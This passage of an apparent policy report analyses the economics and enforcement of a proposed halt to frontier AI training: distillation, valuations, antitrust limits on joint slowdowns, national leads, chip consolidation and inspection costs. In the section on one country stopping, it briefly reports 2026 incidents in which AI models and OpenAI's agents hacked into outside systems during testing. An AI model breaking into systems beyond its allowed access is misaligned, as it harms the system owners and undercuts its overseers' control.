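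The protection would also be incomplete from the start, because at least six companies own general-purpose models above the ceiling: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. If they had spare chips and similar models, they would be tempted to undercut one another until prices fell close to the cost of running the chips. High profits would last only if one model stayed clearly better for some jobs, customers found it hard to switch, or computing power became scarce.

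### How quickly could rivals copy a model?

The cheapest way to copy a model's abilities is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems, to transfer abilities from its R1 model to several smaller ones.

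The draft agreement's limit on post-training would do little to prevent this. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it takes roughly 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A rival could train it on about 450 billion tokens of another model's answers within the limit of 10^23 FLOP. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, those answers would cost $9 million. A rival could avoid asking for permission by staying below 10^22 FLOP, and could still use 45 billion tokens.

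Leading developers' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling their models, and the developers can block accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests. They can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which gives a copier less to learn from. Under the draft agreement, the coalition could make copying harder by refusing to approve larger distillation runs.

The size of their models might protect the leaders better than any of these measures. A smaller model can learn to imitate a larger one's answers to common questions without learning to solve the hardest problems. If that happens, rivals would soon drive down the price of routine work, such as summarising documents, while the leaders kept charging a premium for long software projects and scientific research.

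PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. Suppose 60 percent of the example company's price is a premium over what a cheap rival charges for a slightly weaker model, and that this premium halves every six to twelve months too. With the other assumptions unchanged and no further growth in use, the results would be as follows.

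| Half-life of the premium | Price fall after one year | Profit after one year | Price fall after three years | Profit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 45% | $0.7 billion | 59% | −$11 billion |
| 12 months | 30% | $13 billion | 53% | −$5.6 billion |
| 36 months | 12% | $28 billion | 30% | $13 billion |

PitchBook's range applies to a market in which rivals can train larger models. During a halt, rivals could catch up only through distillation, small updates and better software, so a lead would probably last longer. The three-year half-life is a guess at how long it would last. If that guess is right, the leading developers would stay profitable for several years, though the contracts that start later could still wipe out the gain.

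### Open-weight models and price competition

Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. Anyone with enough chips can run one and sell its output, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of computing. Customers will pay more for a closed model only if it does the job better or if switching would be too much trouble.

Companies could also add to this competition during a halt by publishing models they already had. In 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which took 38 times as much training compute as the draft agreement would allow. A company that earns its money from other businesses might publish a strong model to weaken its rivals, unless the coalition forbade it. Stolen models would also add to the competition. Today a stolen model loses much of its value once its owner releases a better one, but during a halt it might remain among the best for years.

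PitchBook thinks customers have another reason to stay, because switching costs last longer than a lead on benchmarks. A bank that has connected Claude to its internal systems, trained its staff and passed a security review would have to repeat much of that work with another model. Open-weight models may match Claude's test scores without offering the same connections and support. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. For most of them, a slightly cheaper model would not justify a difficult move.

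A long halt would weaken this advantage. Today, a company that spends a year moving to a rival's model may find that its old supplier has since overtaken the rival. If the models stopped changing, the company could compare them carefully, build software that worked with several and make the suppliers bid for its business.

The supply of chips could outweigh all of this. Early in a halt, developers would have surplus chips, which would push prices down. If use kept growing while the coalition limited chip production, the surplus could become a shortage. Prices would then rise even for ordinary models, and Anthropic's long-term contracts would become an advantage if they fixed the price of compute. Companies without such contracts would pay more, and data centre owners would take much of the profit.

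The companies' cash flow would therefore most likely improve at first, but pressure to cut prices would then grow. Owners of the best models could earn unusually high profits for a year or two. Unless chips were scarce, they would probably struggle to sustain those profits for a decade, because competitors could cheaply copy models that were no longer improving.

### What investors have already paid for

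Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At a profit of 15 cents on the dollar, this revenue would produce about $10 billion a year before tax. A buyer who expected no growth might pay 20 times that, or $200 billion. The other $1.3 trillion depends on Anthropic becoming far more profitable than it is now.

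Some of that value would survive a halt, because existing models could still find more customers. If the example company kept its prices and earned $38.5 billion a year, it would be worth about $770 billion at the same multiple, roughly half of Anthropic's value at listing. If it had to halve its prices, it would make no profit, and its shares would be worth little more than its cash plus what investors would pay for the chance that the halt would end.

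Anthropic could survive a fall in its valuation for some time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of the sale proceeds may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed them to sell shares. Even if Anthropic received all the proceeds, its total funds would have covered only about a quarter of what it had committed to spend.

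OpenAI depends more on investors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November and had put off any stock market listing until 2027. With an adjusted loss of nearly $11 billion a quarter, it would need to cut research spending very quickly if investors stopped providing money. A lower valuation would also make its shares less attractive as pay, so it would have to offer employees more cash or lose some of them.

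OpenAI has a broader base of customers. About half of its revenue comes from consumers, and more than 100 million people pay for subscriptions, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). Someone who pays a monthly fee for help with letters and homework has less reason to compare models than a software company that spends millions on tokens. OpenAI might therefore keep its consumer revenue even if competition drove down prices for businesses.

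### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The largest technology companies could withstand a halt more easily because they earn most of their money from other products. Google's parent, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $112 billion in 2024, and about three quarters of its revenue came from advertising. Meta made $69 billion, almost entirely from advertising, and Microsoft made $129 billion in the year to June 2025 from office software, cloud computing and other businesses. With profits of this size, any of the three could run an AI service at a loss for years.

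Microsoft and Google also sell AI as part of other products. If competition made models cheaper, Microsoft would earn less from selling access but would pay less to run the assistant in its office software. Google could use a cheap model to improve search and keep people looking at advertisements. Specialised developers have few other products, so a fall in the price of models would hurt them much more.

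Google and Microsoft would still lose money if their customers ran into trouble. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about 6 percent of Microsoft's revenue in its latest financial year at the time. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Forlini reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, and that they buy its models while selling competing ones. If Anthropic could not pay for its data centres, these companies could lose rent and the value of their shares in it, but they might take over many of its customers.

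Meta depends less on other developers' spending because it has historically built data centres for its own use. It would have to find other uses for its training chips, and many of them could help choose which posts and advertisements to show. But if its best model was behind when the halt began, Meta would have trouble catching up. It could buy access to a rival's model, and it could also publish its own model to bring down the rival's prices.

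## Who gains ground if only some companies or countries stop?

The estimates so far assume that every large developer stops at once. If some continue, they gain customers and influence from those that stop. A partial halt also yields less safety for what it costs, because another developer soon builds the models that the others gave up.

| Who stops | Who catches up | How soon | What the ones that stop lose |
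|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Its American rivals | Weeks to months | Customers and the premium for having the best model |
| The United States | Chinese developers | About six months | The national lead in AI and sales abroad |
| The United States and China | Developers in other countries | A couple of years, if nobody enforces the ban on outsiders | The joint lead, and later the safety that the halt had bought |

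The times for the two national cases come from Scher and colleagues. The time for a single company is a rough guess based on how often the leading developers release new models.

### One company stops

If one leading developer stopped training, its customers could move to a better model as soon as a rival released one. They would lose little, and most of what the company lost would go to its competitors. AI development would hardly slow down, because at least five other companies have trained models above the draft agreement's limit.

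Companies that kept training might feel slightly less pressure to hurry. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence too, and that it could still set an example if it were in second place.

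Many people who build these models want a way to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Their reason was that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

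Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, even if other developers continued. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But if Anthropic alone stopped using AI to build better AI, it would leave that advantage to its rivals.

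Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but says it doesn't always.

Anthropic's latest voluntary steps are much smaller than a halt. They include a trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, and a six-week delay to a pre-training run. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly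 higher. The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, so the run starts later but uses better methods.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies might make more money if they all stopped together. Suppose two rivals each earn $10 billion a year while both train new models, and would each earn $12 billion if both stopped, because they would save the cost of training and keep their prices. If only one stops, it earns $2 billion and the other earns $14 billion. Each company earns more by continuing, whatever its rival does. It earns $14 billion instead of $12 billion if the rival stops, and $10 billion instead of $2 billion if the rival continues. So both continue, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had stopped, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

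A binding contract to halt training would keep any of the companies from gaining ground by continuing while the others stopped, but it might be illegal. Part of the companies' extra profit from halting would come from customers, who would get fewer new models and might pay more for old ones. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually find the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits. Companies that make such an agreement risk criminal fines, and customers can sue them for three times what they lost.

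Good intentions may not protect companies from competition law if they agree to halt training together. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that it could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to hold back technology that could clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the agreement.

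How a court would treat a joint slowdown in AI is uncertain. Judges might see a limit on training as a restriction on research instead of output, and weigh its benefits against its harms. But few company lawyers would want to take that risk. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Some critics suspect that the companies' motives are commercial. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry dismissed their calls for a slowdown as "self-serving". He argued that warnings of danger work as hype before share sales, and that a slowdown could hide already weakening growth. The prisoner's dilemma gives this suspicion some support, since a joint slowdown could be both sincere and profitable.

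Competition law leaves several options open. Any company can slow down by itself, and companies can jointly lobby for a law that binds them all. They can usually agree on safety standards too, as long as they don't use the standards to limit competition. Congress could exempt a joint slowdown from competition law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against competition lawsuits, as the government did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. If governments imposed a halt by treaty and statute, it would avoid the conflict with competition law, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal.

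### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that developers of frontier models should set up:

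- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers should also make sure that models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
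- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. For now, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits the size or pace of training, so a signatory can train faster than its rivals without breaking any promise. The accord may make each model safer, but it does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

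### One country stops

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States halted large-scale training, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Epoch AI published a similar figure in January 2026, estimating that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

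The figure may have changed since AI research sped up in the summer of 2026. It also compares only released models, and American developers may have stronger ones in internal use. A gap in months is also a poor guide to how long a slower competitor would take to close it. Suppose American developers now make a year's worth of progress in six months because their own models help with the research. A Chinese company that is six months behind and still works at the old pace would need a year to reach the Americans' current level.

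Companies can catch up faster by copying American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too little to need permission even under the draft agreement.

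Nobody knows how far behind the Chinese models would be without this material, because the companies' skilled researchers also develop their own methods, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned from them. But distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. During an American halt, Chinese developers could use it to approach the level of the last American models, perhaps in less than six months. After that, they would have no better models to copy, and their progress might slow.

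A halt only in the United States would hurt American users less than a worldwide one, because they could switch to Chinese models once those became better, unless their government banned them. It would hurt American developers much more, because their foreign customers could switch too. The government would lose a military and diplomatic advantage that is hard to value in dollars. If only China stopped, the most advanced models would improve almost as quickly, because American companies make them.

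President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, oppose slowing down. Slashdot reports that in September Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would benefit only China, while Huang told developers to "Run as fast as you can". Trump would be largely right about who gained commercially if only the United States slowed down. Huang, whose company sells the chips, thinks developers need no new rules and can hold back a product until they know it is safe. But holding back products would not have prevented the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems, because those happened during testing, before any decision about release.

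OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a position closer to Amodei's. He called it a "wake-up call" when OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, and said people were right to be afraid of AI. He and xAI's Elon Musk had both recently called for a slower pace. OpenAI also put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

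### How much time can a lead buy?

A country can use up its lead quickly by stopping or gradually by slowing down, but the total delay to its own progress is the same. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and both are advancing at the same pace. If American developers stop, China catches up in seven months. If they slow to half speed, China takes 14 months to catch up, but the American frontier advances by seven months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is again seven months. For a lead of *L* months and an American pace that is a fraction *p* of China's, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *p*) months and the delay is always *L*.

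Slowing down may still be better than stopping, because safety researchers would have newer models to study. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas current ones are a "gold mine". He hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than a seven-month lead could provide, so he also wants to lengthen the lead by keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, and that he thinks the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

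In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause because of the lost benefits, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and because he believes developers can make it safe. He instead proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, and limits on how fast companies can improve AI. One such limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

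Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while their government looked for ways to slow China.

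If the United States paused first, China could drag out the talks. If they failed after four months, a seven-month American lead would have shrunk to three months, and American developers would have less room to be careful than before. Waiting for a signed agreement would protect the lead, but neither side would have shown any willingness to stop. An American pause with a published end date would limit the loss but show less willingness to stop than an open-ended one.

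China may not get the chance to respond. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal on 2 October, despite progress at his summit with President Xi Jinping. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### Could a coalition hold without everyone?

If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. They are unsure how much longer it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. The agreement they propose is meant to gain more time by keeping outsiders from getting enough chips.

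In a post on the discussion site LessWrong, MIRI argues that a coalition could do this without every country's help because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a couple of plants in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to copy each step, but MIRI considers its progress slow. If China, the United States and their close allies were in the coalition, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art chips, and its existing chips would gradually wear out.

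Outsiders might try to rent chips instead. The coalition would prevent this by monitoring how its members' data centres used their chips, including for customers who connected from abroad.

Countries that already own many chips would be the biggest gap in this plan. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 H100s would cost around $310 million, which many governments could afford. In nine months at 35 percent of full speed, they could complete a training run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the compute used to train GPT-4. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years the same cluster could produce a model as capable as Grok 4. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips must join, but thinks a state with few chips would need many years of better algorithms to make up the difference.

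To encourage countries to join the coalition, MIRI proposes that members could use its data centres for beneficial work, and that richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and might face sanctions. If one of them moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to cyberattacks on the project and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

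Members would also ban AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that foreign companies couldn't undercut their own. This would protect the coalition's developers but harm its users. If an outside company built a better medical assistant, patients in member countries could not use it. As outside models improved, users would miss out on more, and members would be more tempted to leave the agreement.

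People are harder to control than chips. MIRI worries that even a few leading researchers could greatly strengthen a programme outside the coalition. The draft agreement would forbid citizens of member countries to help with banned research anywhere, and those who did could face arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for other countries to hire. But a researcher who had already settled abroad might have little reason to fear arrest, and could bring useful knowledge without taking any files.

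MIRI compares the coalition's task with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Some countries that feared Iran's nuclear programme repeatedly sabotaged it, and most of the world imposed sanctions on North Korea, which built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has survived that failure, but MIRI believes that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, so by its reasoning the coalition could not allow even one failure. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because North Korea could mine its own uranium, whereas no country outside the coalition could easily make its own advanced chips.

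A member might also break the agreement if it thought it could reach superintelligence before the others could stop it. MIRI expects the others to sabotage such a project, but concedes that they might restart their own programmes if they doubted sabotage would work. They could do so quickly, because the draft agreement lets members keep their chips. This makes the threat to retaliate more credible, but it also means one serious violation could restart the race within weeks.

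## What would it cost to put AI chips into monitored facilities?

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, coalition members could keep their AI chips only where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Article V requires compute consolidation, which means bringing AI chips into a limited number of declared data centres. Article VI covers tracking new chips from the factory onwards, and Article VII covers inspection. Most owners who would have to move their chips have small clusters, but a few hundred very large sites could account for most of the cost.

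### What an owner would have to do

The rules apply to any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Nvidia usually sells H100s in servers of eight, so a laboratory with two servers would be exempt until it added a third in the same building. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips come in racks of 72, and a single rack would far exceed the limit.

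The owner would report the chips to its government, which would have 120 days to give the technical body a register of their locations, types, serial numbers and connections. The chips would also have to be in a declared facility within those 120 days. The government would then update the register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each facility from an international airport within 12 hours.

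Owners of data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally keep their chips in place after adding cameras, seals and better security. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to send their chips to a declared facility and use them remotely, but would keep ownership. The draft does not specify what happens to clusters between those sizes, but presumably the chips could stay if the owner could secure the building.

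After that, the owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. For a large site, this would be a nuisance but not a serious expense. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and every replacement took an extra two weeks, about 0.2 percent of the site's chips would be missing at any time. The owner could avoid most of that by keeping spares in the building.

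The power-off rule could cost much more. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

New AI chips would go straight from monitored factories to declared facilities, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Inspectors would have few factories to monitor, but they would need to count a large number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

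### How many chips and sites the rules would affect

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, with 40 million running. About 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

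According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Nearly all of their chips are presumably in large data centres and could stay there.

Nobody has published a list of every AI cluster and its size. Scher and colleagues estimated the distribution of cluster sizes by fitting a Pareto curve to the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In this curve, a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. The table uses the same kind of curve to divide 40 million running H100-equivalents among sites. It rests on two rough assumptions, that the largest site has a million H100-equivalents and that sites become about ten times rarer for every hundredfold increase in size.

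| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Number of sites | H100-equivalents at those sites | Share of the total | What the owner would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 360 | 36 million | 90% | Keep them in place and add monitoring |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 870 | 2.7 million | 7% | Probably keep them in place |
| More than 16, up to 1,000 | 8,700 | 1.1 million | 3% | Move them |
| 16 or fewer | Not estimated | 0.2 million | 0.4% | Nothing |

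The number of small clusters is the least certain figure. The true number could be several times higher, because universities and companies rarely announce purchases of a few servers. But many small owners already rent space in a commercial data centre. If the operator declared the whole building, their chips would not have to move.

Smuggled chips would be harder to find, and their owners would have a good reason not to report them unless their government offered an amnesty. *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter post, estimates that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the upper end, China would have almost twice as many chips as the official sales figures suggest.

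### Moving a university's cluster

Suppose a university has 64 H100s in eight servers, which would have cost about $2 million in 2025. The servers draw about 80 kilowatts. The university finds space in a declared data centre for $200 per kilowatt per month. The move takes three weeks, during which it rents replacement chips for $2.50 per chip-hour. All these prices are assumptions. The table leaves out electricity because the university would pay for it in either place.

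| Item | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, paperwork and approval | $30,000 | |
| Dismantling, transport and reinstallation, at $5,000 per server | $40,000 | |
| Insurance for the journey, at 1% of the chips' value | $20,000 | |
| Replacement chips for three weeks | $81,000 | |
| Data-centre space | | $192,000 |
| Network link to the campus | | $60,000 |
| Technicians at the new site | | $20,000 |
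| Total | $171,000 | $272,000 |

Over four years, discounted at 3 percent, this comes to about $1.2 million, or nearly 60 percent of what the chips cost. Most of it is rent, so the university would recover some of the money if it had another use for its old machine room. Keeping the chips would still be much cheaper than renting replacements, which would cost $1.4 million a year if the university used them around the clock. But if it used its chips less than about a fifth of the time, it would do better to sell them and rent others as needed.

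Most researchers would notice little difference after the move, since they probably already log in from their offices. Those with large datasets would wait longer for transfers, because copying 100 terabytes over a link of 10 gigabits a second takes almost a day. If the university installed a link faster than 25 gigabits a second, any AI chips left on campus might count as part of the same cluster and have to move too. Researchers who study the hardware itself, such as its cooling or the connections between servers, would need permission to visit.

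If every small cluster cost as much per chip as this one, moving 1.1 million H100-equivalents would cost about $3 billion upfront and $4.7 billion a year. Larger clusters would be cheaper per chip, and owners who already rent space would pay little extra. The total would be higher if there are many more small clusters than estimated.

The relocated chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If no spare capacity existed, building it would cost perhaps $17 billion, excluding the chips. The rent in the example would pay for this over time, so it is not an additional cost. But new buildings need grid connections and planning permission, and Americans are increasingly opposed to having data centres nearby. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports survey results showing that opposition rose by 12 percentage points in four months.

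The deadline may therefore matter more than the distance. Article V gives everyone 120 days, but according to an appendix to the same draft, authorities may take up to two years to register the smallest clusters. The longer schedule is more realistic. If owners had to switch off 1.1 million H100-equivalents for six months while they waited for space, and would otherwise have used them half the time, they would lose about $6 billion worth of computing at $2.50 per chip-hour, twice the cost of the move. Letting them keep using the chips until space was ready would avoid most of the loss but would also give them more time to hide some of the chips.

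### A one-gigawatt site idle for a month

For a large data centre, the main cost would come from any time it spent switched off. The New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power and a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. A one-gigawatt site with the same proportions would have about 636,000 H100-equivalents and cost $32 billion.

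If the owner sold all of this capacity in bulk for $1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, it would earn about $700 million in a 730-hour month. With the chips off, it would lose that income and save about $44 million on electricity, at $60 per megawatt-hour. The net loss would be around $650 million a month, or $21 million a day. At the $2.50 that the university paid, the monthly loss would be $1.1 billion.

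The loss would be smaller if the chips had no other work to do. If they had been training a frontier model, the halt would already have stopped that work, and the owner would lose only what the chips could have earned from inference. But customers would probably want that inference capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American AI companies can't get enough chips.

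Shutting down every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month would cost about $37 billion, more than ten times the estimated cost of moving all the small clusters. This figure is based on market prices and may be too low, because suddenly losing 90 percent of the world's AI capacity would interrupt services that customers value at far more than they pay.

To prevent such a shutdown, Scher and colleagues want large sites to keep running from the first day while inspectors watch for smuggled chips. They suggest that companies install cameras and limits on network links before the agreement takes effect. This would be worth the money, since equipment costing $20 million would pay for itself by preventing a single idle day at a one-gigawatt site.

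### What inspectors would cost

The obvious comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Its regular safeguards budget is around €160 million a year (a little under $200 million), or less than $300,000 per facility.

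AI data centres would need closer monitoring than stored uranium. An IAEA inspector can seal a container of uranium and check months later whether anyone has opened it, but a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model within minutes. Article VII therefore calls for continuous verification.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. It charges plant owners roughly $300 an hour for its staff, so two full-time inspectors cost about $1 million a year. Two inspectors at each of the 360 largest AI sites would therefore cost about $360 million a year, but two people could not cover a site around the clock, and the United States and China would each want their own inspectors.

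A stricter arrangement would have one American inspector, one Chinese inspector and one from the technical body on duty at each large site around the clock. Covering nights, weekends and holidays takes about five people per post, so each site would need 15. At $300,000 per person, including housing and travel, that is $4.5 million per site and $1.6 billion for all 360. Two daytime inspectors at each of the 870 medium sites would add about $500 million, and equipment, laboratories and surprise visits might cost another $500 million. The total would be about $2.6 billion a year, more than a dozen times the IAEA's safeguards budget.

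The inspectors would cost less than one cent per H100-equivalent per hour. Shutting down a one-gigawatt site for a day would cost as much as employing its inspectors for nearly five years, so hiring too few inspectors would lose more money than it saved if owners had to switch off their chips while they waited. The harder problem might be finding 7,000 people who understand AI hardware and whom both governments trust, since many of them could earn more at the companies they would inspect.

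If data centres kept getting larger, inspection would become cheaper per chip. Epoch AI found that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of 2030 would perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second, equal to about 20 million H100s. That is more than were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and one team could watch them all. Under a halt, however, companies would have less reason to build a site that large.

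### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could also make forbidden training difficult by slowing the connections between chips. When many chips train a model, each works on part of the data and must regularly share its results with the others so that they update the same parameters. Inference usually needs much less communication. Article VII would let the technical body restrict the speed of these connections, as well as the speed and numerical precision of the chips.

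The largest models do not fit on one server. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. At one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 35 chips, spread over five servers. At half a byte each, they would still need 18 chips. Anyone running Kimi K3 entirely on H100s would need a declared cluster, even though the model is free to download.

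How far slow links would slow the model down depends on how the operator divides it among servers. If the model, like many large ones, uses only a few of its parts for each token, the servers holding those parts must exchange data at every step. If they exchange 10 megabytes per token, a standard server with eight H100s, which can send about 3,200 gigabits a second, could send enough data for 40,000 tokens a second. A cap of 25 gigabits a second would reduce that to about 310, shared among all the server's users. The operator could instead give each server a block of consecutive steps, so that it passed on a much smaller result, but this would use the chips less efficiently.

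A cap on links between racks would slow newer hardware less. A GB200 rack has 72 chips and more than 13 terabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 fits inside one rack and would hardly slow down. But the cap would also be less effective, because a single rack at half its peak speed would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling for new models in about 64 days, and the 10^23 limit for old ones in less than a week. Inspectors would need another way to see what each rack was doing.

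Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run long, multi-step AI agent tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so better links probably contributed. A strict cap would undo some of that gain for owners of older servers, who include many universities and small firms.

### Confidentiality and dependence

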